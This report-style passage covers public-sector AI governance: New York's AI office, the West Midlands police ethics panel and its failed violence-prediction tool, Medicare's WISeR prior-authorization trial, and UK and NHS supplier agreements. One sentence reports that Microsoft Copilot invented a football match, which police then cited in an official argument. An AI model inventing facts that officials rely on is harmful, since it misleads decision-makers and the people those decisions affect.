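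Campaigners doubted that the bills were strong enough. The New York Civil Liberties Union had opposed the 2024 drafts because they lacked clear requirements and covered too little (hearing transcript, citymeetings.nyc, 2024). Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the council a month before the vote that the legislation did not specify the standards or audit criteria. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of the city, wondered whether City Hall would make the office part of its approval process, and whether reviews would be quick enough to avoid holding up agencies' work (Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, 2025).

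The office was due by June 2026. By late August the new administration of Mayor Zohran Mamdani had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). That month DiNapoli published a follow-up audit. The city had set up a steering committee and started to assess the risks of AI tools, but the assessments were voluntary and it still had no complete inventory. More than eight years after Local Law 49 called for recommendations on what the city should do for people harmed by its systems, it also had no formal procedure or dedicated place for public complaints. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly implemented each of his three 2023 recommendations, and that people still disagreed about the definition of AI.

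### How the West Midlands committee works

Each police area in England and Wales outside a few big cities has an elected police and crime commissioner, who sets the force's budget and priorities, while a chief constable runs its operations. In 2019 the West Midlands commissioner and the force set up an ethics committee to advise them on data projects. Most of these projects come from the force's Data Analytics Lab, which builds statistical models from police records.

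The two offices recruit members from universities, industry, charities and public bodies, and people from policing also take part. Marion Oswald, a law professor, chairs the committee. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) records that Jonathan Jardine would sit on the committee as the senior representative of the commissioner's office, so the committee is not wholly separate from the people it advises.

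The committee meets at least four times a year, and before each meeting the force sends members a paper on each project. For instance, West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) reported that a chief superintendent had requested an analysis of the events that tend to precede a person's involvement in serious violence. It named the assistant chief constable responsible and the legal duty the work was meant to help the force meet. Members can therefore question a named officer about a specific plan, which New York's task force could rarely do.

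The committee can advise the force to go ahead, to go ahead after minor or major changes, to supply more information, or to drop the project. The chief constable decides. The commissioner publishes the papers and minutes, so outsiders can compare the advice with what the force does later. Members also don't face the condition Ofqual set for the statisticians in 2020, when it would consult them only under a non-disclosure agreement.

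### The tool for predicting serious violence

In November 2019 the committee received a proposal for a tool called Most Serious Violence. It came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police. The project's founding partners included the Metropolitan Police, six other forces and the National Crime Agency. The tool was meant to estimate whether someone already in police records would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. It used information such as the person's age, the time since their first recorded crime, their links to other people in the records and how often the word "knife" appeared in intelligence reports about them. The briefing, published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019), described the tool as "nearly ready" for operational use.

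Members sent written comments the following March, and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) published them with the project team's replies. One member was unsure what the team wanted from the committee on the violence tool, but offered to put the team in touch with staff in the seven local councils. The team agreed that it needed a plan for consulting the public, but thought this would have to wait until the Covid crisis eased.

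The team had reported precision of up to 75%, meaning that up to 75% of the people the tool flagged would go on to offend. The project's data scientists then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. WIRED reported in August 2020 that correcting the error reduced precision to between 14% and 19% for the West Midlands and between 9% and 18% for West Yorkshire, the other force whose data they had used.

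| | Flagged people who would offend, out of 100 | Flagged people who would not, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best figure before the correction | 75 | 25 |
| West Midlands, corrected | 14 to 19 | 81 to 86 |
| West Yorkshire, corrected | 9 to 18 | 82 to 91 |

The committee did not find the error and had little chance of doing so. People can learn from a briefing what a model is for and how accurate its developers think it is, but to find a mistake in the code, someone has to inspect the code or rebuild the model. An independent technical audit might have caught the error sooner.

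The corrected tool might still have been of some use. Very few people commit a first offence with a gun or knife, so even a precision of 14% might be many times better than choosing people from the records at random. If the police only wanted to offer a place at a youth club, they might accept that most of the people they approached would never have hurt anyone. They would find it much harder to justify watching or searching 100 people to find 14. The project team concluded that it could not predict first offences with any useful precision. The committee unanimously refused a proposal to continue the work in its current form, and the police never used the tool operationally.

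### Forecasts for places

The committee has also considered models that forecast crime by area. In July 2020 it received a briefing on predicting violence (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). The Home Office had recently given the force £7.62 million, and then another £4.9 million, to reduce serious violence in public places.

By 2023 the force had tested two models that forecast knife crime and serious violence for the next four weeks. A task force of 26 officers used the results to choose where to patrol. West Midlands Police (2023) found that the average error for knife crime was 18% lower than with the traditional method of sending officers to past hotspots.

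A common way to calculate this kind of error is to add up the differences between the forecast and the actual number of crimes in each area, then divide by the total number of crimes. Suppose three areas have five, three and no knife crimes in a month, and the old method forecasts three, three and two. The differences add up to four, and there were eight crimes, so the error is 50%. An error 18% lower would be 41%.

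This is an improvement in forecasting, though the force evaluated its own model and the figure does not show whether the patrols prevented any violence. A wrong forecast about an area is less serious for any one person than a wrong forecast about that person, although residents of heavily patrolled streets may still face more stops and searches. The committee received the evaluation after the models had been in use, so it could compare the force's early promises with the results.

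### What interviews can establish

*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence* evaluates the committee using 26 interviews and other methods. Oswald, the committee's chair, led the study, so the researchers knew the committee well but were not independent of it.

Interviews are a good way to learn whether police staff changed their plans because of a committee member's question, but they are unreliable for calculating how often the force followed advice, because people may forget projects or remember their own role too favourably. A count from the minutes would also be hard to interpret, because much of the advice consists of requests for more information. It would miss any projects that staff altered or abandoned before the committee saw them because they expected objections, and it would give a minor change to a privacy notice the same weight as a vote against predicting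 violence.

The committee still exists, and the force now calls it the Ethics Panel. In a December 2025 reply to an information request, West Midlands Police said it was using four machine learning models and referred the requester to the panel's published papers. The panel's future is uncertain. The commissioner's office had to win a court case in 2024 to avoid being merged into the regional mayor's, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. Someone else will then have to decide whether to keep the panel and publish its advice.

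### Two national boards

National advisory boards have proved easier to end. The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, with an independent board to advise ministers on data and AI. Its first chair was Roger Taylor, who also chaired Ofqual during the 2020 grading dispute. Ministers planned to give the centre a legal basis but never did. They did not replace the board members when their terms expired in September 2023, and in February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside a government department.

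The board still had some lasting influence. In 2020 the centre recommended that public bodies be required to publish information about algorithms that affect significant decisions, and its staff then helped develop the template for the UK's algorithm register. The requirement for departments came more than three years after the recommendation.

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and academics. They advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports, and in November 2024 the department published a framework of voluntary responsibilities for developers and operators. Two months later, on the first day of President Trump's second term, the department ended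 all memberships of its advisory committees, including the board's. The board never checked the department's own use of AI against travellers and migrants. Several members ran companies that hoped to sell AI to government, which gave them expertise but also a commercial interest in the advice.

### Whether advice without a veto is decoration

New York's experience supports the view that a body without access or a veto is mostly symbolic. The task force's main practical result was an officer's post that lasted 25 months, and the council had to pass two further sets of laws to pursue aims already in Vacca's bill or the task force's mandate. A veto would not have helped the members much, because they could hardly have blocked systems they did not know about.

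The West Midlands panel is the best evidence against that view. When the force proposed a model to assess the risk of stalking and harassment, members recognised that it might prevent harm, but worried that it would produce many false positives and false negatives and amount to predictive policing. They asked to see it again after more development. The force has also sought the panel's advice when it had no model to promote, for example on whether to upload all indecent images from investigations to a national database. Officers would have little reason to do this if they thought the panel was only for show.

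The violence tool is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it first appears, because its precision had collapsed before the vote and the force might well have dropped it anyway. But someone had still proposed to continue, and the committee's unanimous refusal made that much harder to defend, especially since it was public. The refusal applied only in the West Midlands, so none of the partner forces had to accept it.

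There are reasons to keep such a body advisory. Police staff may be more willing to seek advice on a rough idea from people who cannot block it, and the chief constable, who is legally responsible for the force, should not be able to blame a committee for a bad decision. A right to see every project would preserve these advantages. The panel depends on the force to bring projects to it, which works poorly for general-purpose software that officers can open on their own computers. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that Microsoft Copilot had generated a fictitious football match, which the force cited when arguing to keep Maccabi Tel Aviv fans out of a game in Birmingham. No statistical model was involved, and an officer who asks a chatbot about a football club is unlikely to consider this a project that needs ethical advice.

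## Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval, run by paid contractors

In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a trial in which private companies use AI to help decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing when they approve one. A clinician must review a request before a company refuses it. By the end of March the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters or patterns of refusals. Most of CMS's letters became public only in October, through a lawsuit.

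The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company in each state. It covers 13 treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds, fusion of bones in the neck, and implanted nerve stimulators for incontinence or sleep apnoea.

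Advance approval, known as prior authorization, is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans received nearly 53 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Traditional Medicare received about 625,000, or two for every 100 people. WISeR is one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

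### One request, from the clinic to a refusal

Suppose Ruth, a 74-year-old in Spokane, has severe back pain. On Monday her doctor asks Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, to approve a steroid injection. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), last revised in May 2026, sets out what should happen next.

Virtix first checks that Ruth has traditional Medicare, that the injection is on the list and that the form is complete. If her Medicare number is wrong, Virtix dismisses the request without considering her medical need, and the doctor has to start again. Otherwise, its software and clinicians compare her records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, the software may approve a request but may not refuse one. An approval lasts 120 days.

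CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. Ruth's answer is therefore due on Thursday. Her clinic also needs a tracking number before Medicare will pay, and Virtix says the regular Medicare contractor takes another 48 to 72 hours to assign one. Even if everyone is on time, the clinic may not have the number until Sunday.

Suppose the notes on Ruth's physiotherapy are missing and a clinician at Virtix refuses the request. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. Her doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

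If that fails, Ruth still has no formal appeal. Medicare's appeals process deals with claims for payment, and there is no claim until she has had the injection. Her doctor would have to treat her, submit a bill that Medicare will automatically deny, and then appeal. Ruth or the clinic might take that financial risk for a $400 injection, but few people would for a $20,000 implant. A low number of successful appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the refusals were right.

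The doctor could instead have given the injection without asking for approval first. Medicare would then have held the bill while Virtix requested Ruth's records, and the clinic would have had 45 days to send them. CMS therefore describes prior authorization as optional, but a doctor who skips it treats the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing a claim, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. It pays a WISeR contractor for each refusal that stands:

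Payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

- *B* is the average amount Medicare pays in the area when a patient has the treatment, excluding the patient's own share.
- *d* is the proportion of 2025 claims for the treatment in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. CMS deducts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway.
- 0.25 is the contractor's share of the saving.
- *q* is a quality multiplier of 1, 0.95 or 0.9.

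The prices and the 5% discount in this example are invented.

| | Steroid injection | Implanted nerve stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average Medicare payment (*B*) | $400 | $20,000 |
| After a 5% discount (*d*) | $380 | $19,000 |
| Contractor's fee for a refusal, best quality score | $95 | $4,750 |
| Contractor's fee for a refusal, worst quality score | $85.50 | $4,275 |
| Contractor's fee for an approval | $0 | $0 |

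The contractor gets no fee for refusing a request if the doctor resubmits it within 120 days and wins approval. If Medicare pays the claim after an appeal, CMS takes back any fee it has already paid.

But the guide does not limit fees to refusals on medical grounds. If Ruth's doctor never sends the missing notes, perhaps because the clinic is short of staff or Ruth has given up, Virtix earns the same $95 as it would for preventing a useless injection. The formula also counts the average cost of the injection as saved, even if Medicare later pays for a different treatment for Ruth.

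A contractor risks little by issuing a doubtful refusal. If the doctor gets it overturned, the contractor earns nothing, the same as if it had approved the request. It has to handle the resubmission or appeal and may lose quality points, but the payment formula includes no fine for wrong refusals.

### Quality scores, exemptions and penalties

CMS scores contractors on measures such as timeliness, accuracy and the experience of doctors and hospitals. A contractor with at least 85% of the available points keeps its full fee. One with 60% to 84% loses 5%, and one below 60% loses 10%.

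This is a weak deterrent. A contractor with the best score would earn $19,000 from 200 lasting refusals of Ruth's injection. If its score fell to the lowest band, it would need only 223 lasting refusals to earn slightly more.

Under a scheme that began in July 2026, providers are exempt from the reviews for a year or more if they make at least 10 requests in an assessment period and at least 90% are approved. Contractors can accept a lower approval rate but cannot require a higher one. They may ask an exempt provider for records up to 10 times a year to check that the treatment still meets the rules.

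The exemption should help busy specialists whose requests are nearly always sound. A doctor who makes only ten requests can still qualify after one refusal but not after two, so two mistakes by the contractor could deny her the exemption. A practice that makes fewer than ten requests cannot qualify. Contractors earn nothing by refusing requests from exempt doctors, so they have no financial reason to exempt more doctors than CMS requires.

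Besides using the quality score, CMS can audit contractors, order them to correct problems and withhold their payments. These powers could cost a contractor far more than 10% of its fees, but only if CMS notices a problem and acts on it.

### The arguments for and against the trial

Traditional Medicare generally pays doctors for each treatment, so they have a financial reason to provide more treatments, just as WISeR contractors have a financial reason to refuse them. GAO has estimated that staff manually review less than 1% of claims. In its request for applications, CMS cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, but that figure covers the whole health system, not just these 13 treatments.

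Unnecessary care can harm patients, as can delayed care. An operation that will not help still exposes the patient to anaesthetic, infection and a period of recovery. CMS (2025) said that the trial would help patients avoid such care and make prior authorization faster than Medicare's existing process. It also stressed that the coverage rules would stay the same. In theory, a doctor whose patient meets those rules should lose only the time it takes to send the records earlier.

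Doctors complain mainly about the time this takes. Some of those interviewed for Tahir (2026), *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, called the trial "horrendous" and described layers of red tape. Patients' advocates and many Democrats in Congress object most to the fees. Prior authorization is also unpopular in the private plans CMS is copying. Yaver (2026), *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, points out that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to use prior authorization less.

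Critics draw much of their evidence from Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that these plans refused 12% of standard prior authorization requests. Few people appealed, but 67% of appealed refusals were overturned.

The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than two-thirds, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an insurer may change its mind because the doctor has sent a missing document. But the figure shows that many patients who were entitled to treatment got it only because someone persisted. Some people with equally good cases presumably gave up. To find out how many, independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged.

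There is less evidence about AI's own contribution to refusals. DHInsights cites a 2024 report that found Medicare Advantage plans refused more requests after they started using AI in the process. The software may not have caused the increase, since an insurer might tighten its policy and automate its reviews at the same time. The cause may not matter much to patients, because an insurer that wants to refuse more requests can do so more cheaply with software.

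### Delays and refusals in the first months

The contractors had about six months between the trial's announcement and its launch. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. These exchanges are among the roughly 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published in September 2026 after suing CMS for them in March.

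One request in the records had gone unanswered for 83 days. The records also include comments from doctors in Ohio. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, and another had seen three patients cry at the bedside because they had heard nothing about an operation for spinal fractures.

Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, released another 800 pages on 27 October. They include CMS's letters to four contractors, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes:

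| Contractor | State | CMS's complaint | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
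| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable "denial patterns" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. It later ordered one from Virtix because the company had missed deadlines, according to Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. CMS had been privately acknowledging the trial's failures since the winter, although the article called the Virtix order the agency's first acknowledgement of them.

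The best evidence of the effect on patients comes from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that procedures that used to take about two weeks from request to completion often took four to eight. A report by Senator Cantwell's office, which published the survey, said that the University of Washington's health system waited 15 to 20 days on average for a decision and had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. Hospitals lose money and time under the trial, so they are not neutral, but CMS's own letters support their account of the delays.

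Much of the delay seems to have come from poor administration rather than AI. A faulty portal or an unsent letter would delay a patient's care whatever software had assessed her records. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also attributes delays to portal failures in Ohio and mismatched billing data in Arizona. This supports CMS's defence of the technology, but not its decision to launch on time.

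The refusal figures are harder to explain as early problems with a new system. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Private plans approve about 92% of requests, according to PYMNTS. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, said he had expected "some variation" from private plans at the start. The contractors expect approvals to rise as doctors learn which documents to send.

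The comparison with private plans is unfair in one respect, because their 92% covers all kinds of care, while CMS chose the WISeR treatments on suspicion of overuse. A higher refusal rate could mean that the trial is working, or that contractors are refusing valid requests over paperwork. To show which, CMS would have to publish the reasons for refusals and how many requests succeeded on a second attempt. Appeal results would also help, but EFF's list of the records released so far does not mention any.

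### GAO's ruling and the votes in Congress

In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent Congress its notice creating WISeR before the trial began. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed in May 2026, because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims. It also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors.

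GAO could not stop the trial, but its ruling helped senators use a special procedure for cancelling agency rules. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution from Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reported that the resolution's supporters had argued the trial was delaying care for older people.

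Some Republicans also oppose the trial. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have banned federal spending on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to put the ban in its replacement. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027.

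RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has told Senator Maria Cantwell that excessive delays are unacceptable and that he will work with her office to fix them. CMS may still expand the trial. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and some of these would need much faster decisions than a back injection.

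### What patients can find out, and who answers for a wrong refusal

A patient can look up which treatments need approval, which documents her doctor must send and how CMS calculates the contractor's fee. Since the lawsuit, she can also read the contractors' agreements with CMS and all 66 companies' applications to take part. The October records also showed that Palantir had a role in the trial that officials had not disclosed, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program* (2026).

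She can find out little about how the software assesses her records. EFF asked for any tests of its accuracy or bias, and says it is still unclear what data the companies trained it on or what safeguards it has. The federal rules for high-impact AI would require testing if the software's output were a principal basis for refusals, but CMS could reply that a clinician makes each of those decisions. How well the clinician's review protects her depends on facts that are not public, such as how long it takes and how often the clinician disagrees with the software.

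Three parties share responsibility for a refusal. The WISeR contractor makes the decision, the regular Medicare contractor denies the claim because of it, and CMS writes the rules and pays both contractors. Think Global Health reported that two WISeR contractors, Humata in Oklahoma and Cohere in Texas, referred questions about their refusals to CMS. CMS can discipline a contractor for poor performance, but a patient can challenge only the denial of her own claim. She could try to sue for damages, as claimants did in Michigan, but that would probably take years.

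If Ruth has the injection and wins her appeal, Medicare pays for it and Virtix loses its $95, but the appeal does not compensate her for the weeks she spent in pain.

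## Government agreements with AI suppliers

Partnerships with AI companies have mostly helped the British and American governments adopt AI faster. The UK's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not binding and set no rules for decisions about individuals. Purchasing contracts are binding, but they mainly protect a public body's data, money and freedom to leave a supplier. Suppliers can also restrict how governments use AI through their terms of use. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

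### The UK's memoranda of understanding

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed three memoranda in 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

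| Company | Plans for public services | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explore tools that help people find government information and services online | Research on AI risks with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models; data on how people use AI at work |
| OpenAI | Identify uses throughout government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Possible investment in computing infrastructure; more sharing of technical information |
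| Google | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; develop a version of its Gemini model for England's national curriculum | Priority access to its scientific tools for UK researchers, and to its newest models for the AI Security Institute |

Much of the wording is tentative. For example, Google "may offer" engineers to departments. Its memorandum, the most precise of the three, lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments and gives Google no advantage in future bids for government work. Even so, a company that has spent months exploring uses with officials will probably understand their needs better than a rival does.

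None of the memoranda lists decisions that AI should not make, requires departments to tell people when they use AI, or gives people a way to complain. The closest provisions are mentions of privacy and trust in Anthropic's memorandum, UK safety standards in OpenAI's, and data protection law in Google's. The memoranda can fairly be read as statements of intent, with the ordinary law on automated decisions still applying, but on that reading they add no protection of their own.

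In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named none but pointed to joint projects and the AI Security Institute's work. The institute had found weaknesses in the companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens before release. This is the best evidence that partnership can restrain a supplier as well as help it sell. However, the institute looks for serious risks from the models themselves, and its tests would not show whether a benefits office was using a model fairly.

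### From a memorandum to a public service

Within a year of signing its memorandum with Anthropic, the government chose the company to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website. Anthropic calls this one of the first major outcomes of the agreement. The assistant will first advise people looking for work, and can remember their earlier conversations if they allow it. DSIT planned to pilot it before a wider launch. Anthropic's engineers are working with civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself.

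The UK government used OpenAI's models before its memorandum with the company. According to the government's announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, officials already used GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat, an earlier tool that also ran on OpenAI's technology, now uses Anthropic's Claude. A government can evidently change supplier when the model is one replaceable part of a service it runs.

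An AI assistant that only gives advice can still cost someone money. If it wrongly tells a person that they do not qualify for help with training costs, they may believe it and never apply. They then have no decision to appeal against, because no official has refused them anything.

### US rules for buying AI

The White House budget office, OMB, issued its purchasing rules on 3 April 2025, the same day as its rules for using AI. Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers new contracts and renewals from about October 2025. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that happen to include AI. Its main terms concern testing, data and lock-in:

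- Agencies must be able to test and monitor a system during the contract. If the use is high-impact, the contract must also let the agency meet the minimum practices, such as an impact assessment.
- Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.
- Agencies should seek clear prices, data and models that they can move elsewhere, and help with passing knowledge to their own staff or a new supplier.

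A right to test is useful only if an agency exercises it, and ICE said it had not tested the models behind Mobile Fortify.

Lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier it would rather leave because switching is too expensive or difficult. Suppose a rival could run a system for £8 million a year, but switching would cost £6 million. Over a two-year contract the rival would cost £22 million, so the current supplier could charge almost £11 million a year and still be cheaper. If portable data cut the switching cost to £1 million, the current supplier would have to charge less than £8.5 million a year to stay cheaper.

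### The NHS contract with Palantir

The NHS Federated Data Platform connects information that health organisations in England keep in separate systems. Staff can use it to schedule operations, manage waiting lists and plan services (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). An error in the information it displays could affect how soon a hospital sees someone, although the platform does not decide who gets treatment. A group of companies led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023, worth up to £330 million over seven years.

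According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the contract allows Palantir to process patients' data only as NHS users direct. The company cannot sell the data, even in anonymised form, or use it to train an AI model. The data must stay in the UK.

NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) has a clause on records, reports and audits and a separate schedule on audit rights. Palantir, the supplier, must provide any information that NHS England reasonably requests to check whether the company is meeting its obligations. In an extreme event, the NHS can take control of the service.

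Palantir must give three months' notice of most new software and upgrades, but updates to its cloud service are exempt. The schedules to NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* list only one product, a cloud subscription to Palantir's Foundry, so the notice rule appears not to cover routine changes to the software the NHS uses. Waiting three months for every cloud update would be impractical, but hospitals need some way of finding out when an update changes what staff see.

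### Publishing the contract

NHS England published its patient data contract with Palantir just before Christmas 2023, with 417 of the 586 pages blank. Digital Health's *NHSE to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions* (2024) reports that NHS England agreed to release more after a legal letter from the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts. A fuller version was available by 28 March 2024, according to Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024).

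NHS England and Palantir signed the contract on 22 November. NHS lawyers said the pages were blank because NHS England had still been negotiating some of the terms in mid-December, including the clause on personal data. A buyer usually has less bargaining power once it has signed, and Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract then carried on negotiating* argues that Palantir got the contract before the talks had finished.

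HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, found numerous safeguards in the hidden text that might have reassured people, including a ban on sending personal data abroad without the NHS's written consent. But the published schedules still leave out the entire description of Palantir's solution, on the grounds of commercial interests. They also make all pricing information confidential until five years after the contract ends.

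### Why Palantir is staying until 2029

NHS England's contract with Palantir began in March 2024 with a first term of three years. NHS England can extend it by two years and then twice by one year, to March 2031. The contract ends in March 2027 unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants to continue, although people often call that date a break clause. Ministers therefore did not have to cancel the contract to stop using Palantir, but they did need a replacement.

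NHS England says it has avoided lock-in. Hospitals' own patient record systems remain separate from the platform, staff can export data at any time, and the contract sets terms for moving to another supplier. The NHS also owns the data model and the tools it commissioned. But Palantir owns Foundry, so a hospital that has built a scheduling tool on it might have to rebuild much of that tool if it changed supplier.

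In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the public sector depended on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government appeared "worryingly comfortable" with this. They wanted ministers to let the Palantir contract end in 2027 and either build a replacement or find a British one, according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). They also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

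The government's reply, which the committee summarised in October, accepted part of this. Ministers promised a strategy against lock-in, with more use of open standards, but would not say whether they would keep Palantir. They also said their financial systems could not produce yearly figures for spending on digital transformation, which will make it hard to tell whether dependence is growing. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, as saying that the abolition of DSIT, the department that had signed the memoranda with AI companies, had added to concerns about who was responsible for this work.

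On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029. A review had concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). The platform also seemed to be working, which was a reason to keep it. The government's own assessors had rated the programme "Green", or on track, in July 2025. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir to leave immediately. The government was partly responsible for having only four months to change supplier, because it had known the deadline since it signed the contract.

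The government could again have too little time to change contractors. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a new contractor will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, which means it would finish between January and June 2029. The current two-year extension runs out in March 2029. Even the earliest finish would leave less than three months for the change, and the review's estimate was more than four. Unless the government starts sooner or plans for an overlap, it may need one of the remaining one-year extensions. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

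### The Open Rights Group's critique

In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues more broadly against dependence on suppliers. According to the paper, public sector AI spending covers more than 1,500 contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. He argues that the UK has offered companies access to public services in return for foreign investment, and that the resulting systems get no meaningful scrutiny.

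The spending total does not measure how many of these systems affect decisions about people, or how well they work. The claim about scrutiny is also too sweeping, because outsiders did eventually force disclosures about the benefits department's fraud model. But the paper's proposals address a gap in the agreements. A public body would need separate authorisation before using a system for each new purpose. High-risk approvals would expire, and public bodies would have to report incidents. An independent authority would enforce the rules, so the people harmed would not have to find the faults themselves.

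The paper also recommends open-source alternatives to suppliers' software. These would make it easier to inspect systems and change contractors, but a public body can treat people just as badly with software it owns.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use".

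Officials said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic ruled out, but that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop the limits. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not yet adapted to AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

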